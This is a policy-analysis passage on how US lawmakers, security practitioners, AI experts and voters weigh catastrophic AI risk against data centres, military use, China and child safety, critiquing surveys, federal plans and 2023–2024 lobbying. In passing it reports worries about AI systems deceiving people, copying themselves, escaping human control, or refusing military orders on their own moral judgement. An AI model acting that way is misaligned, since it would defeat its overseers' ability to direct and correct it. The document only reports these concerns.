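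Other concerns besides catastrophic risk also got little space. Environmental harm, which includes AI's energy use, came up in only three reports, so there is no sign that data centres were drawing attention away from catastrophic risk at that stage. Only one report raised competitive dynamics, and the repository has no separate category for harm to children. The study therefore can't be used to rank catastrophic risk against all four of the other priorities.

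The committees also wrote more about the benefits of AI than about its risks of any kind. The researchers scored each report 0, 1 or 2 for how fully it discussed AI's benefits in each sector, and did the same for risks. In government services, the benefits scored 30 of a possible 36 points and the risks 21. No committee mentioned any risk from AI in agriculture.

None of this predicts very well what a state will do. California and Illinois are among the 18 states, and both have since passed laws on frontier models. California's report in the sample dates from 2023, two years before the legislature passed SB 53. The researchers stopped looking in a state once they had found one committee, so the sample leaves out a 2025 report on frontier models by a group that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had convened.

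### Who in Congress talks about powerful AI

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to do something similar for every member of Congress. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. A second, GPT-4o, then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how far they focused on competition with China. The work cost a few hundred dollars. It seems to date from around the start of 2026, so it would not include anything members said about the later Hugging Face hack.

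Claude found no substantial quotes from 151 members of Congress, more than a quarter of the total. The author judged that only about 20 members took AGI seriously and named 21, roughly 4% of Congress.

Seven of the 21, six Republicans and the Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin, are mainly concerned with China. Representative Nancy Mace, a Republican, said that if the country fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". The other fourteen show at least some concern about safety. They are nine Democrats, four Republicans and the independent Bernie Sanders. The evidence for some of them is weak. Senator Chris Murphy talks more about lost jobs, Senator Mike Rounds about technology with both civilian and military uses, and the author rates Representative Dan Crenshaw only as "maybe" concerned with safety.

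A third of the members of Congress who expect very powerful AI see it mainly as something to build before China does. The views of these seven members suggest that politicians can understand how capable AI might become without worrying about extinction, contrary to what people who do worry about it sometimes assume. The sample is too small to show how common this view would be if more of Congress paid attention.

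The scan's list of names is much more reliable than its scores, because the author checked the quotations in the post and anyone can look them up. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score, and the author's script averaged the scores by probability instead of taking the most likely one. If GPT-4o gave equal probability to 90 and 30, the member got 60, the same as a member for whom it gave nearly all the probability to 60. The scores therefore don't show how uncertain the model was about what the politician meant.

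The China scale measures how exclusively members talk about China rather than how high they rank it. It gives 0 to members who do not mention China or think it irrelevant, 50 to those who cite it among other reasons, and 100 to those who cite it as their only reason. A senator who gave ten speeches on China and ten on child safety would therefore score lower than one whose only speech was about China.

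The scores also don't distinguish well between silence and a failed search. The 151 members may have said nothing of substance about AI, or Claude may have missed a local interview or a committee hearing. The author spot-checked some of the scores and found them reasonable but noisy. A better test would have several people score a sample of members without seeing the model's answers, and measure how often they agreed with it and with each other. Until somebody does that, small differences between members or parties in the plots mean little. The author reports that most of the members who worry most about existential risk are Democrats, but says the plot looks mostly like noise.

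### Three federal documents

Many people contribute to a government document, and it often contains what they could agree on. The Bipartisan House Task Force on AI, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, released its 273-page report in December 2024 (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, 2025). The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding rules on advanced AI, objected in *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety* (2025) that the word "catastrophic" occurs only once in the report, in a footnote.

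The count covers only one word. The task force also recommended evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in light of what AI can do, and many people would call those threats catastrophic. The report is also a poor guide to Lieu's own views. He has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally", according to the LessWrong scan.

The second document, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), was published in July. Its introduction describes a race for "global dominance" in AI, which the plan aims to win through faster innovation, more infrastructure and stronger exports. The words "catastrophic", "extinction" and "loss of control" do not appear. But one section acknowledges that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.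 It puts CAISI in charge of testing frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) lists this section first among the plan's promising parts, but cautions that the plan's value will depend on how agencies carry it out.

Two other sections bear on catastrophic risk. One acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and calls for a research programme on control and interpretability (finding out why a model produces a given answer). The stated reason is that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. People worried about losing control of AI would want much the same research for a different reason.

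The other, on biosecurity, would require every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It also calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". That is stricter than the language on testing models, which puts no explicit duty on AI companies.

In March 2026 the White House released its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of laws it wanted Congress to pass. It contains more than two dozen recommendations in seven sections, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). The section on children comes first, followed by those on communities, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, the workforce and the preemption of state AI laws.

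The framework mentions frontier models in a single clause, in its section on communities. The clause asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies "possess sufficient technical capacity to understand frontier AI model capabilities" and plan for any concerns, in consultation with developers. It sits between a recommendation on scams that target the elderly and another on grants for small businesses. It does not mention testing, although agencies would almost certainly need to test models to understand their capabilities. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* that risks from frontier AI are not a major focus of the framework. The administration also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to write rules for AI.

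The two White House documents treat the five concerns very differently.

| Concern | Action Plan, July 2025 | Legislative framework, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Tests of frontier models, research on control, screening of DNA orders | One clause on agencies' understanding of frontier models |
| Data centres | Faster permits, use of federal land, a larger grid | Faster permits, no rise in household electricity costs because of data centres |
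| Military use | Wider use of AI by the armed forces, priority access to computing in an emergency | No section |
| Competition with China | Tighter export controls, checks on Chinese models, resistance to Chinese influence in international bodies | No section |
| Child safety | No section, though it praises a law against sexual deepfakes | First section, with parental controls, age checks and protection against exploitation and self-harm |

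The framework, published eight months after the Action Plan, adds a section on child safety, puts it first, and drops the sections on military use and China. The two documents have different purposes, so these changes don't show that the administration's priorities changed. The Action Plan mostly gives tasks to federal agencies, which can test models and enforce export controls without a new law. The framework recommends that Congress pass laws, and it follows up a December 2025 executive order that sought a uniform national policy.

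The order of the framework may also reflect bargaining. The administration wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and an earlier attempt to stop states from passing such laws for ten years had lost by 99 votes to 1, according to FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework*. A proposal that opens with protecting children is easier to vote for than one that opens with overriding state laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), which announced the framework, gave children's wellbeing and monthly electricity bills as examples of what worried Americans. That is consistent with bargaining, but also with the simpler explanation that officials were responding to voters.

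The framework treats frontier models only briefly, but the administration returned to them in a later executive order. The order sets up a classified process for measuring the models' cyber capabilities and asks participating developers to give the government access to the most capable models before release, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### What members raised at a roundtable

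Members of Congress speak more freely when they do not have to agree on a text. On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with company executives and academics. An account on the website of one participant, the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), lists the concerns that members raised:

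- James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be putting sensitive government data into chatbots.
- William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the law should forbid AI systems from using someone's likeness in pornographic images.
- John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might stop US forces from taking lethal action because it had reached a moral conclusion of its own.
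- Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised the use of AI in the war with Iran, its energy consumption and its effect on the climate.
- Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution" if Congress did not prepare for the effects of AI on people in its districts.
- Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would put safeguards in place before "the house is on fire".
- Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

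Many members also worried about Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers because it appeared able to hack major institutions.

Members raised these concerns without being prompted by a questionnaire, so the concerns show what came to their minds. Only Crane clearly raised extinction, though Frost and the members who brought up Mythos also had large-scale harm in mind. McGuire also worried about control, but he feared a machine that would refuse to kill, which is the opposite of the usual worry. The account does not report any member raising competition with China, which is surprising because the LessWrong scan found that most members were thinking about China when they spoke about AI. The closest remark came from a panelist, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall, who warned that the country could lose its competitive edge on AI if Congress did not act on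 national security concerns. Eric Burlison, whom the scan describes as concerned only with losing the race to China, praised the industry and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

One subcommittee meeting can't show what the whole House thinks, and a reporter chose which remarks to include. Still, the panel's answer to Crane suggests that a legislator could think extinction unlikely and support much of what people who fear it are asking for. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said of AI, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but went on to urge the government to fund serious research on AI safety.

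### What word counts miss

A search for "extinction" or "catastrophic" would miss Crane's question, the plainest statement of the fear at the roundtable, because it contains neither word. Official vocabulary also changes while the work goes on. In June 2025 the commerce secretary changed the name of the government's AI Safety Institute to CAISI. Its tasks still included evaluating models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, as the House Science Committee (2026) noted when preparing a hearing. A count of the word "safety" would have fallen with the renaming even if the testing had not changed.

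Counting sections instead of words causes other problems. The Action Plan has 30 sections. Three deal mainly with frontier-model risks or biosecurity, four with export controls or Chinese influence, two with military use and two with civilian data centres and their power supply. By that count, catastrophic risk ranks above data centres, even though one of the plan's three parts is devoted to infrastructure. Coders could also disagree about how to classify a section. The one on testing frontier models describes the dangers of American models as a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have, so one coder might file it under catastrophic risk and another under competition with China.

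The clauses differ in what they require and of whom. The biosecurity clause sets a condition for federal money and calls for enforcement. The testing clause names an agency but relies on companies to cooperate, and the framework's clause on frontier models lets Congress decide which agencies need more expertise. The framework sets a specific goal for electricity, that households should not pay more because of new data centres, but does not explain how to achieve it. These differences matter more than how often a word appears, although even a strict clause has no effect until someone carries it out.

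Speeches have the same limitation, because a member who sounds worried about AI can still find a flaw in every bill and a reason to vote against it. A commenter on the LessWrong scan who had recently started working in policy warned that some of the politicians who explain an issue best are also the most beholden to special interests.

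## What officials, security specialists and voters say when asked

In a survey, everyone gets the same question, including officials who never mention catastrophic risk in a speech. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked national security practitioners how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, how much risk of one they would accept and which AI threats worried them most.

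*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that IST sent to 350 people, of whom 111 completed it between 30 April and 15 July. IST recruited through its professional contacts and participants' suggestions, and offered each participant $150. Of those who completed the survey, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior National Security Council staff. Only 17% of those with government experience, or about 16 people, had worked in Congress or for one of its support agencies. IST pooled their answers with everyone else's, so the results are a poor guide to what legislators think.

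IST ran the project in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions, advised on the questions and supplied two of the report's four authors.

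Self-selection is a bigger worry. About a third of those invited completed the survey, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample probably contains too many people who already consider AI an important policy issue. If invitees who saw at least a 5% chance of catastrophe were twice as likely to take part as the others, a survey result of 40% would correspond to only 25% of all those invited. Nobody knows the real ratio. The invitation list also came largely from the contacts of a think tank that works on catastrophic risk.

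### The figures of 40%, 33% and 61%

The Institute for Security and Technology announced in its press release for *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2050. It defined a catastrophe as killing at least 10 million people. The full report uses a higher cut-off, with 26% of respondents putting the chance at 10% or more.

These are high estimates for an event on the scale of a world war. But 10 million people are about one in 800 of the world's population, and respondents thought extinction was much less likely. A majority put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 50 years below 1%. An answer below 1% could mean 0.9% or one in a million, which would justify very different amounts of spending.

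Each respondent gave a probability that AI would operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it, and the median answer was 33%. IST also wrote in the press release that 33% of respondents expected this outcome, which misdescribes the result. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. At least a quarter of respondents gave 75% or more, and no more than half went above 33%. If expecting something means thinking it more likely than not, between a quarter and a half of respondents expected to lose control.

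The median estimate was a 33% chance of losing control of AI within ten years but less than a 1% chance of extinction within fifty, and the two are hard to reconcile. Respondents may think people could survive alongside systems that nobody controls, or they may have had something milder in mind, such as a hostile program that nobody manages to remove from the internet. In their written answers, several described loss of control as a slow erosion of human oversight. The 33% estimate is therefore weak evidence that security officials fear an AI takeover.

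IST calculated the 61% by comparing how likely each person thought a catastrophe was with how much risk of catastrophe they thought society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Judging by the published percentages, about 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine put both in the same range, and 22 put the risk in a lower range.

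IST added the 25 experts whose estimate of the risk was clearly above their limit to the nine whose estimate and limit were in the same range, such as 1% to 5%. But those nine estimates could have been slightly above or below the limit. Only 45% of the experts clearly thought the risk was too high, although a heading in the report's appendix claims that most put it above their own limit.

The 61% also includes both people who think a catastrophe is fairly likely and people who think it unlikely but will tolerate almost no risk. Of all respondents, 35% set their limit below 1%. Anyone in that group who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% would count towards the 61%, but someone who put it at 15% and would accept 25% would not. Another 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit, so the comparison leaves them out.

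IST's staff have sometimes overstated the results in person as well. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the report's lead author, telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would escape human control within ten years. A median of 33% does not support that claim. She also noted that the survey closed just before the Hugging Face incident, which could well have made respondents more worried.

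### How practitioners ranked other dangers

IST asked respondents to rank their top three AI threats to national security. Adversarial misuse, such as an enemy using AI to make biological or cyber weapons, was in the top three for 72%. Automated disinformation was chosen by 51%, while security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI were each chosen by 39%. Adversarial misuse includes catastrophic risks, such as a biological weapon that could kill millions of people, but it also includes non-lethal cyberattacks. IST showed everyone the options in the same order, which may have helped those near the top of the list.

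On military use, 62% named AI speeding up operations beyond commanders' control as one of their top three concerns. Almost everyone (96%) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. On China, 54% expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the two countries, and only 7% expected it to lower that risk. These answers come from separate questions, so they do not show whether practitioners would rank China above loss of control. The main ranking covered only national security, so it did not compare catastrophic risk with children's safety or household electricity bills.

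One of the military results looks like an error. More than a third of respondents were "extremely concerned" about the lack of international norms for military AI, but nobody gave that rating to any other diplomatic risk on the list, which is hard to believe given how many people answered.

IST came closest to asking about priorities with a question on the balance between speed and safety in AI development. The most popular answer was a balanced approach, at 38%, while 32% favoured safety, either slightly or strongly, and 29% favoured speed. About two-thirds of respondents therefore did not put safety ahead of speed, even though the sample probably overstates concern about AI.

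Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes the magazine's scorecard for Congress, which used votes and public statements to rate every sitting member from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, national security, and data centres. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, while the parties were close on the other four subjects. The scores measure which side members take on each subject, not how much they care about it.

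Neither the IST survey nor the scorecard requires officials to rank catastrophic risk, data centres, military use, competition with China and child safety against one another.

### How AI specialists rate severity

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts from around the world about the 24 categories of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The study, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The panel completed three rounds in late 2025.

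The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause each level of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody would take new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. They also picked the three risks that concerned them most. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

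| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with practical measures | Experts choosing it in their top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Not among the five most chosen |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
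| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | Not among the five most chosen |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can do great harm, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves, whether or not anyone intends the harm. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result. The order of the five means little, because the highest and lowest severity scores differ by only 0.05 points.

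The MIT study's results broadly agree with those of the IST survey, in which practitioners also put weapons and cyberattacks near the top. But the two are not fully independent, because Tkeshelashvili is also one of the MIT study's many co-authors, many of whom served on its panel.

Experts in the MIT study put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 21%, but the study defined catastrophe broadly. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a similar scale to something intangible such as democracy. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates for 2030 of between 0.01% and 0.35%.

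The same definition helps explain why the experts rated environmental harm, the category closest to data centres, surprisingly high. Even with practical measures, they put its chance of becoming catastrophic at 12%, the same as for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. It is much easier to imagine pollution and strained power supplies causing $100 billion of damage than a million deaths. The study can't be used to rank all five policy concerns, because the repository has no category for child safety.

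The MIT figures are also averages, so a few very worried experts could have raised them, unlike the IST survey's median of 33%.

The panel's choices for its top three concerns were widely spread. The most popular risk, weapons and cyberattacks, was chosen by only 26.8% of experts, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had each picked three of the 24 risks at random. Concern didn't always match severity. Relying too heavily on AI, or using it unsafely, ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find some risks outside their field especially vivid, or may care about things that the severity scale leaves out. The two rankings also come from different groups of people, because experts rated severity only for risks they knew about but chose their top concerns from the full list.

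### One exit-poll question for AI and data centres

In NBC's exit poll of November 2026, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, as Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Together these make the widely quoted 56%. News outlets differ on what the question was about. Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says "AI data centers", and Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says both AI and data centres.

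If NBC asked about AI data centres, the answers do not measure concern about AI in general. If it asked about AI and data centres together, nobody can tell from the answers how many voters cared about each. Assuming that everyone who cared about either one said yes, a result of 56% could mean that 50% cared only about data centres and 6% only about AI, that 50% cared only about AI and 6% only about data centres, or that all 56% cared about both.

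CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters. American television networks have long shared exit-poll interviews, so this may be the same finding rather than independent confirmation.

A voter can also call several issues crucial but put only one first. Majorities of young voters, Latinos and women called the cost of living crucial, according to CBS News (2026). Each of those shares is more than twice the 23% for data centres in the NBC poll.

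Polls that make voters choose among issues give much lower figures. In an October NBC poll, only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) records answers to a similar question about voters' top two issues.

| Issue | First choice | First or second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 29% | 46% |
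| Jobs and the economy | 10% | 23% |
| National security | 4% | 8% |
| The environment and climate change | 1% | 6% |
| Artificial intelligence | 1% | 4% |

Voters could therefore have cared a great deal about data centres in November even though hardly any of them put AI first. Reason argues that the 3% is misleadingly low because people mostly dislike data centres for raising electricity prices, and so might have chosen the cost of living instead. That is plausible, but it would make data centres part of a larger complaint about prices rather than a separate top priority. The Echelon list also has only one entry for artificial intelligence, so it can't distinguish voters who fear extinction from those who fear losing a job, and it has no entry for child safety.

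Open questions separate these worries more clearly. In August 2026, survey researchers put one to a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities, and described the answers in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Environmental damage came up in 28% of responses, quality of life in 15%, a broad distrust of AI and its makers in 13%, and higher utility costs in only 10%.

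Those answers cast some doubt on Reason's claim about electricity prices, although people often leave things out when they write their own reasons, and an environmental complaint about water or power can be partly about cost. They also suggest that some opposition to data centres is about AI itself. But people can distrust AI without fearing a catastrophe. One respondent in that group wanted AI to be better regulated and "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale. "Safe" there could refer to anything from faulty advice to mass death.

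Voters' views on AI and data centres are also connected. According to CBS News, most voters think AI does more harm than good, and those voters tend to oppose a data centre near them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as their anger about energy prices. He has an interest in reading the election that way, but if he is right, some voters could not have said how much of their anger was about data centres and how much was about AI.

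### From "how bad?" to "what first?"

An official who agreed with the specialists in these surveys would have little reason to put off catastrophic risk as remote, impossible to reduce or someone else's job. The median IST respondent expected artificial general intelligence by 2032. About three-quarters of respondents thought testing AI models was an effective way to reduce catastrophic risk, though only 44% thought the same of international coordination. The MIT panel rated governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly or primarily responsible for addressing most of the 24 risks. A member of Congress who knows less about AI might disagree on every point, and might also have constituents asking about their electricity bills.

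Even specialists can believe a danger exists without considering it a priority. In the IST survey, 87% of respondents agreed that AI can work out sensitive information from openly available data, but only 6% ranked this among the top three threats to national security.

Surveys could measure priorities much better. A good question for officials would list catastrophic risk, data centres, military use, China and child safety separately, in random order, and ask which one the legislature should deal with first in its current session. It would need to define catastrophic risk plainly, since asking about extinction would get very different answers from asking about $100 billion in damage. Researchers would also have to contact every office in a legislature, or a random sample of them, and report how many refused.

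IST asked respondents to divide 100 points among six areas where AI combines with another technology. Software and cybersecurity received the most, but its average was only 22 points, compared with about 17 for each area under an even split. Using the same format for the five AI concerns would show whether officials who put catastrophic risk first want to give it most of the money or only slightly more than the others.

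## How attention in Washington moved in 2024

Press reports from 2023 and 2024 suggest that some officials used to worry more about an AI catastrophe than they do now. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 are too recent to show whether this is true. According to the press reports, concern about catastrophic risk rose quickly in Washington in 2023 and declined in 2024, while technology companies lobbied against rules proposed by legislators who shared that concern.

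### The high point in 2023

In May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license companies building the most capable models. That summer four senators, led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, organised three briefings for their colleagues, ending with the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate. In the autumn they held nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, with more than 150 experts.

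In early September 2023, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed an AI licensing system run by an independent body. Blumenthal called their framework "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for enforceable protections and hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Congress has never set up such a system. The framework covered much more than catastrophic risk; CSET lists its other aims as legal accountability for harm, national security and international competition, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children.

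On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the government. It also directed agencies to develop ways of testing what such models can do.

Even in 2023, catastrophic risk was one of many AI issues getting attention in Washington. One of the nine forums was about safeguarding against AI risks and another was about national security. Apart from the opening session, the rest covered innovation, jobs, elections, privacy, copyright and sensitive uses of AI such as lending and health care.

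### The dispute over funded fellows

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* traced much of the concern about catastrophe to one funder. Open Philanthropy, financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. By the time of the article, Horizon was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who ran the forums with Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

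Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and weakened privacy. She also thought licensing would entrench a few leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had financial and personal links to Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, saw a conflict of interest in letting fellows draft laws on subjects in which their backers had a stake.

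Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that it had no active role in choosing or placing the fellows, and that rules on frontier models would cost the richest companies most. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it did not expect any particular worldview. Supporters and critics agreed that the network had grown because Congress employed so few people who understood the technology.

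The best evidence of influence concerns Jeff Alstott, who was a researcher rather than a fellow. He worked at RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. He told colleagues elsewhere that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers, and in September he testified to a Senate panel on existential risk. The Republican senator Mitt Romney said that the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", so he was presumably frightened already.

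The article shows that people worried about catastrophe had good access to the Senate, but access is a poor measure of influence. Seven months later, the four senators who had run the forums published their recommendations, which are a better measure. The recommendations did not include licensing, although three of the four senators had Horizon fellows.

### The Romney framework and the Senate roadmap

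On 16 April 2024 Romney and three colleagues, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, sent the Schumer group a framework for federal oversight of frontier models and the hardware they run on. Reed's office described it in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* as the first in Congress to deal exclusively with extreme risks. Under the framework, a federal agency or coordinating body would make sure developers guarded against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The rules would apply only to models more advanced than any that existed at the time.

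All four threats involve people misusing AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could end humanity, welcomed the framework but asked the senators to extend it. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that a system people struggle to control could cause a catastrophe even when its users mean well.

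Schumer's group of four senators, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published its roadmap on 15 May, two days before the deadline for responses to Romney. The roadmap's introduction mentions "potential doomsday scenarios" last in a list of risks. Its first recommendation is to raise federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year, which some news reports gave as a three-year total.

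On risk, the senators asked committees to "consider" rules based on what AI systems can do, and to work out when the government should require testing before a model's release. They were a little firmer on child safety, asking committees to "develop legislation" on AI-made child sexual abuse material. On military use, they wanted committees to assess whether to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons into law. They treated data centres mainly as an energy supply issue and referred to China as a rival throughout.

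The roadmap was weak compared with Blumenthal and Hawley's proposal, and critics could easily read it as a retreat. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) records mostly negative reactions, though IBM's chief executive commended the senators' work. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails". The roadmap was less of a change from the forums it was meant to summarise. One of the nine forums had been on safeguarding against AI risks, and the roadmap's section on that subject takes up roughly a tenth of the recommendations.

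### The campaign led by IBM and Meta

The same month, Politico reported that a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta had persuaded key lawmakers to soften their warnings. Its other members included the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Campaign members argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

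Ted Lieu, co-chair of the House's AI task force, said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by frontier models and called for regulation. A year later he told Politico that "maybe we should be scared", but that he couldn't legislate on fear alone and needed someone to tell him which threat or harm a law was meant to prevent.

Lieu's few published words don't make clear whether his condition required only a specified threat or a harm that had already happened. If a specified threat was enough, Romney had specified four the month before. A law that had to wait for actual harm would come too late to prevent the first AI catastrophe. Legislators do sometimes act on a specified threat alone. Nuclear safety rules, for example, aim at accidents much worse than most countries have ever had.

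His co-chair, Jay Obernolte, was more dismissive. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, he said that more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced models were so dangerous. He called licensing "the wrong path". He thought AI could have very serious negative effects, but not "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world". That remark addresses the science-fiction version of losing control of AI, but not Romney's worry that a terrorist could use a model to help make a biological weapon.

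The companies had commercial reasons to oppose licensing. Meta gives away its models for others to download and modify, which would be hard to do under a licence that held the developer responsible for later uses. But the firms that wanted rules had commercial reasons too, since a licence can keep out competitors.

### SB 1047, the memorandum and the election

The largest fight over catastrophic risk in 2024 took place in California. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down, and they would have faced legal action if their models caused mass casualties or comparable damage. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Elon Musk supported it, and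 Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The legislature passed the bill by wide margins in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law on frontier models.

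On 24 October Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. Much of it aimed to help the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI faster than America's rivals. It also made the AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor) the industry's main contact in government for safety testing. The institute was to check whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, or carry out malicious acts on their own.

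On 5 November Donald Trump won the presidency, and Republicans took the Senate and kept the House. Their platform had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump did on his first day in office. In December the House AI task force, led by Lieu and Obernolte, released its report, which contained very little about catastrophic risk.

### What the lobbying numbers count

If companies changed minds in Congress, lobbying should have increased before the change. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, searched the disclosure forms that lobbyists must file with the House. Its report *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counts 3,410 client-lobbyist relationships on AI-related issues in 2023, up from 1,552 in 2022. A lobbyist hired by two clients counts twice, and the 2023 total represents 2,136 people.

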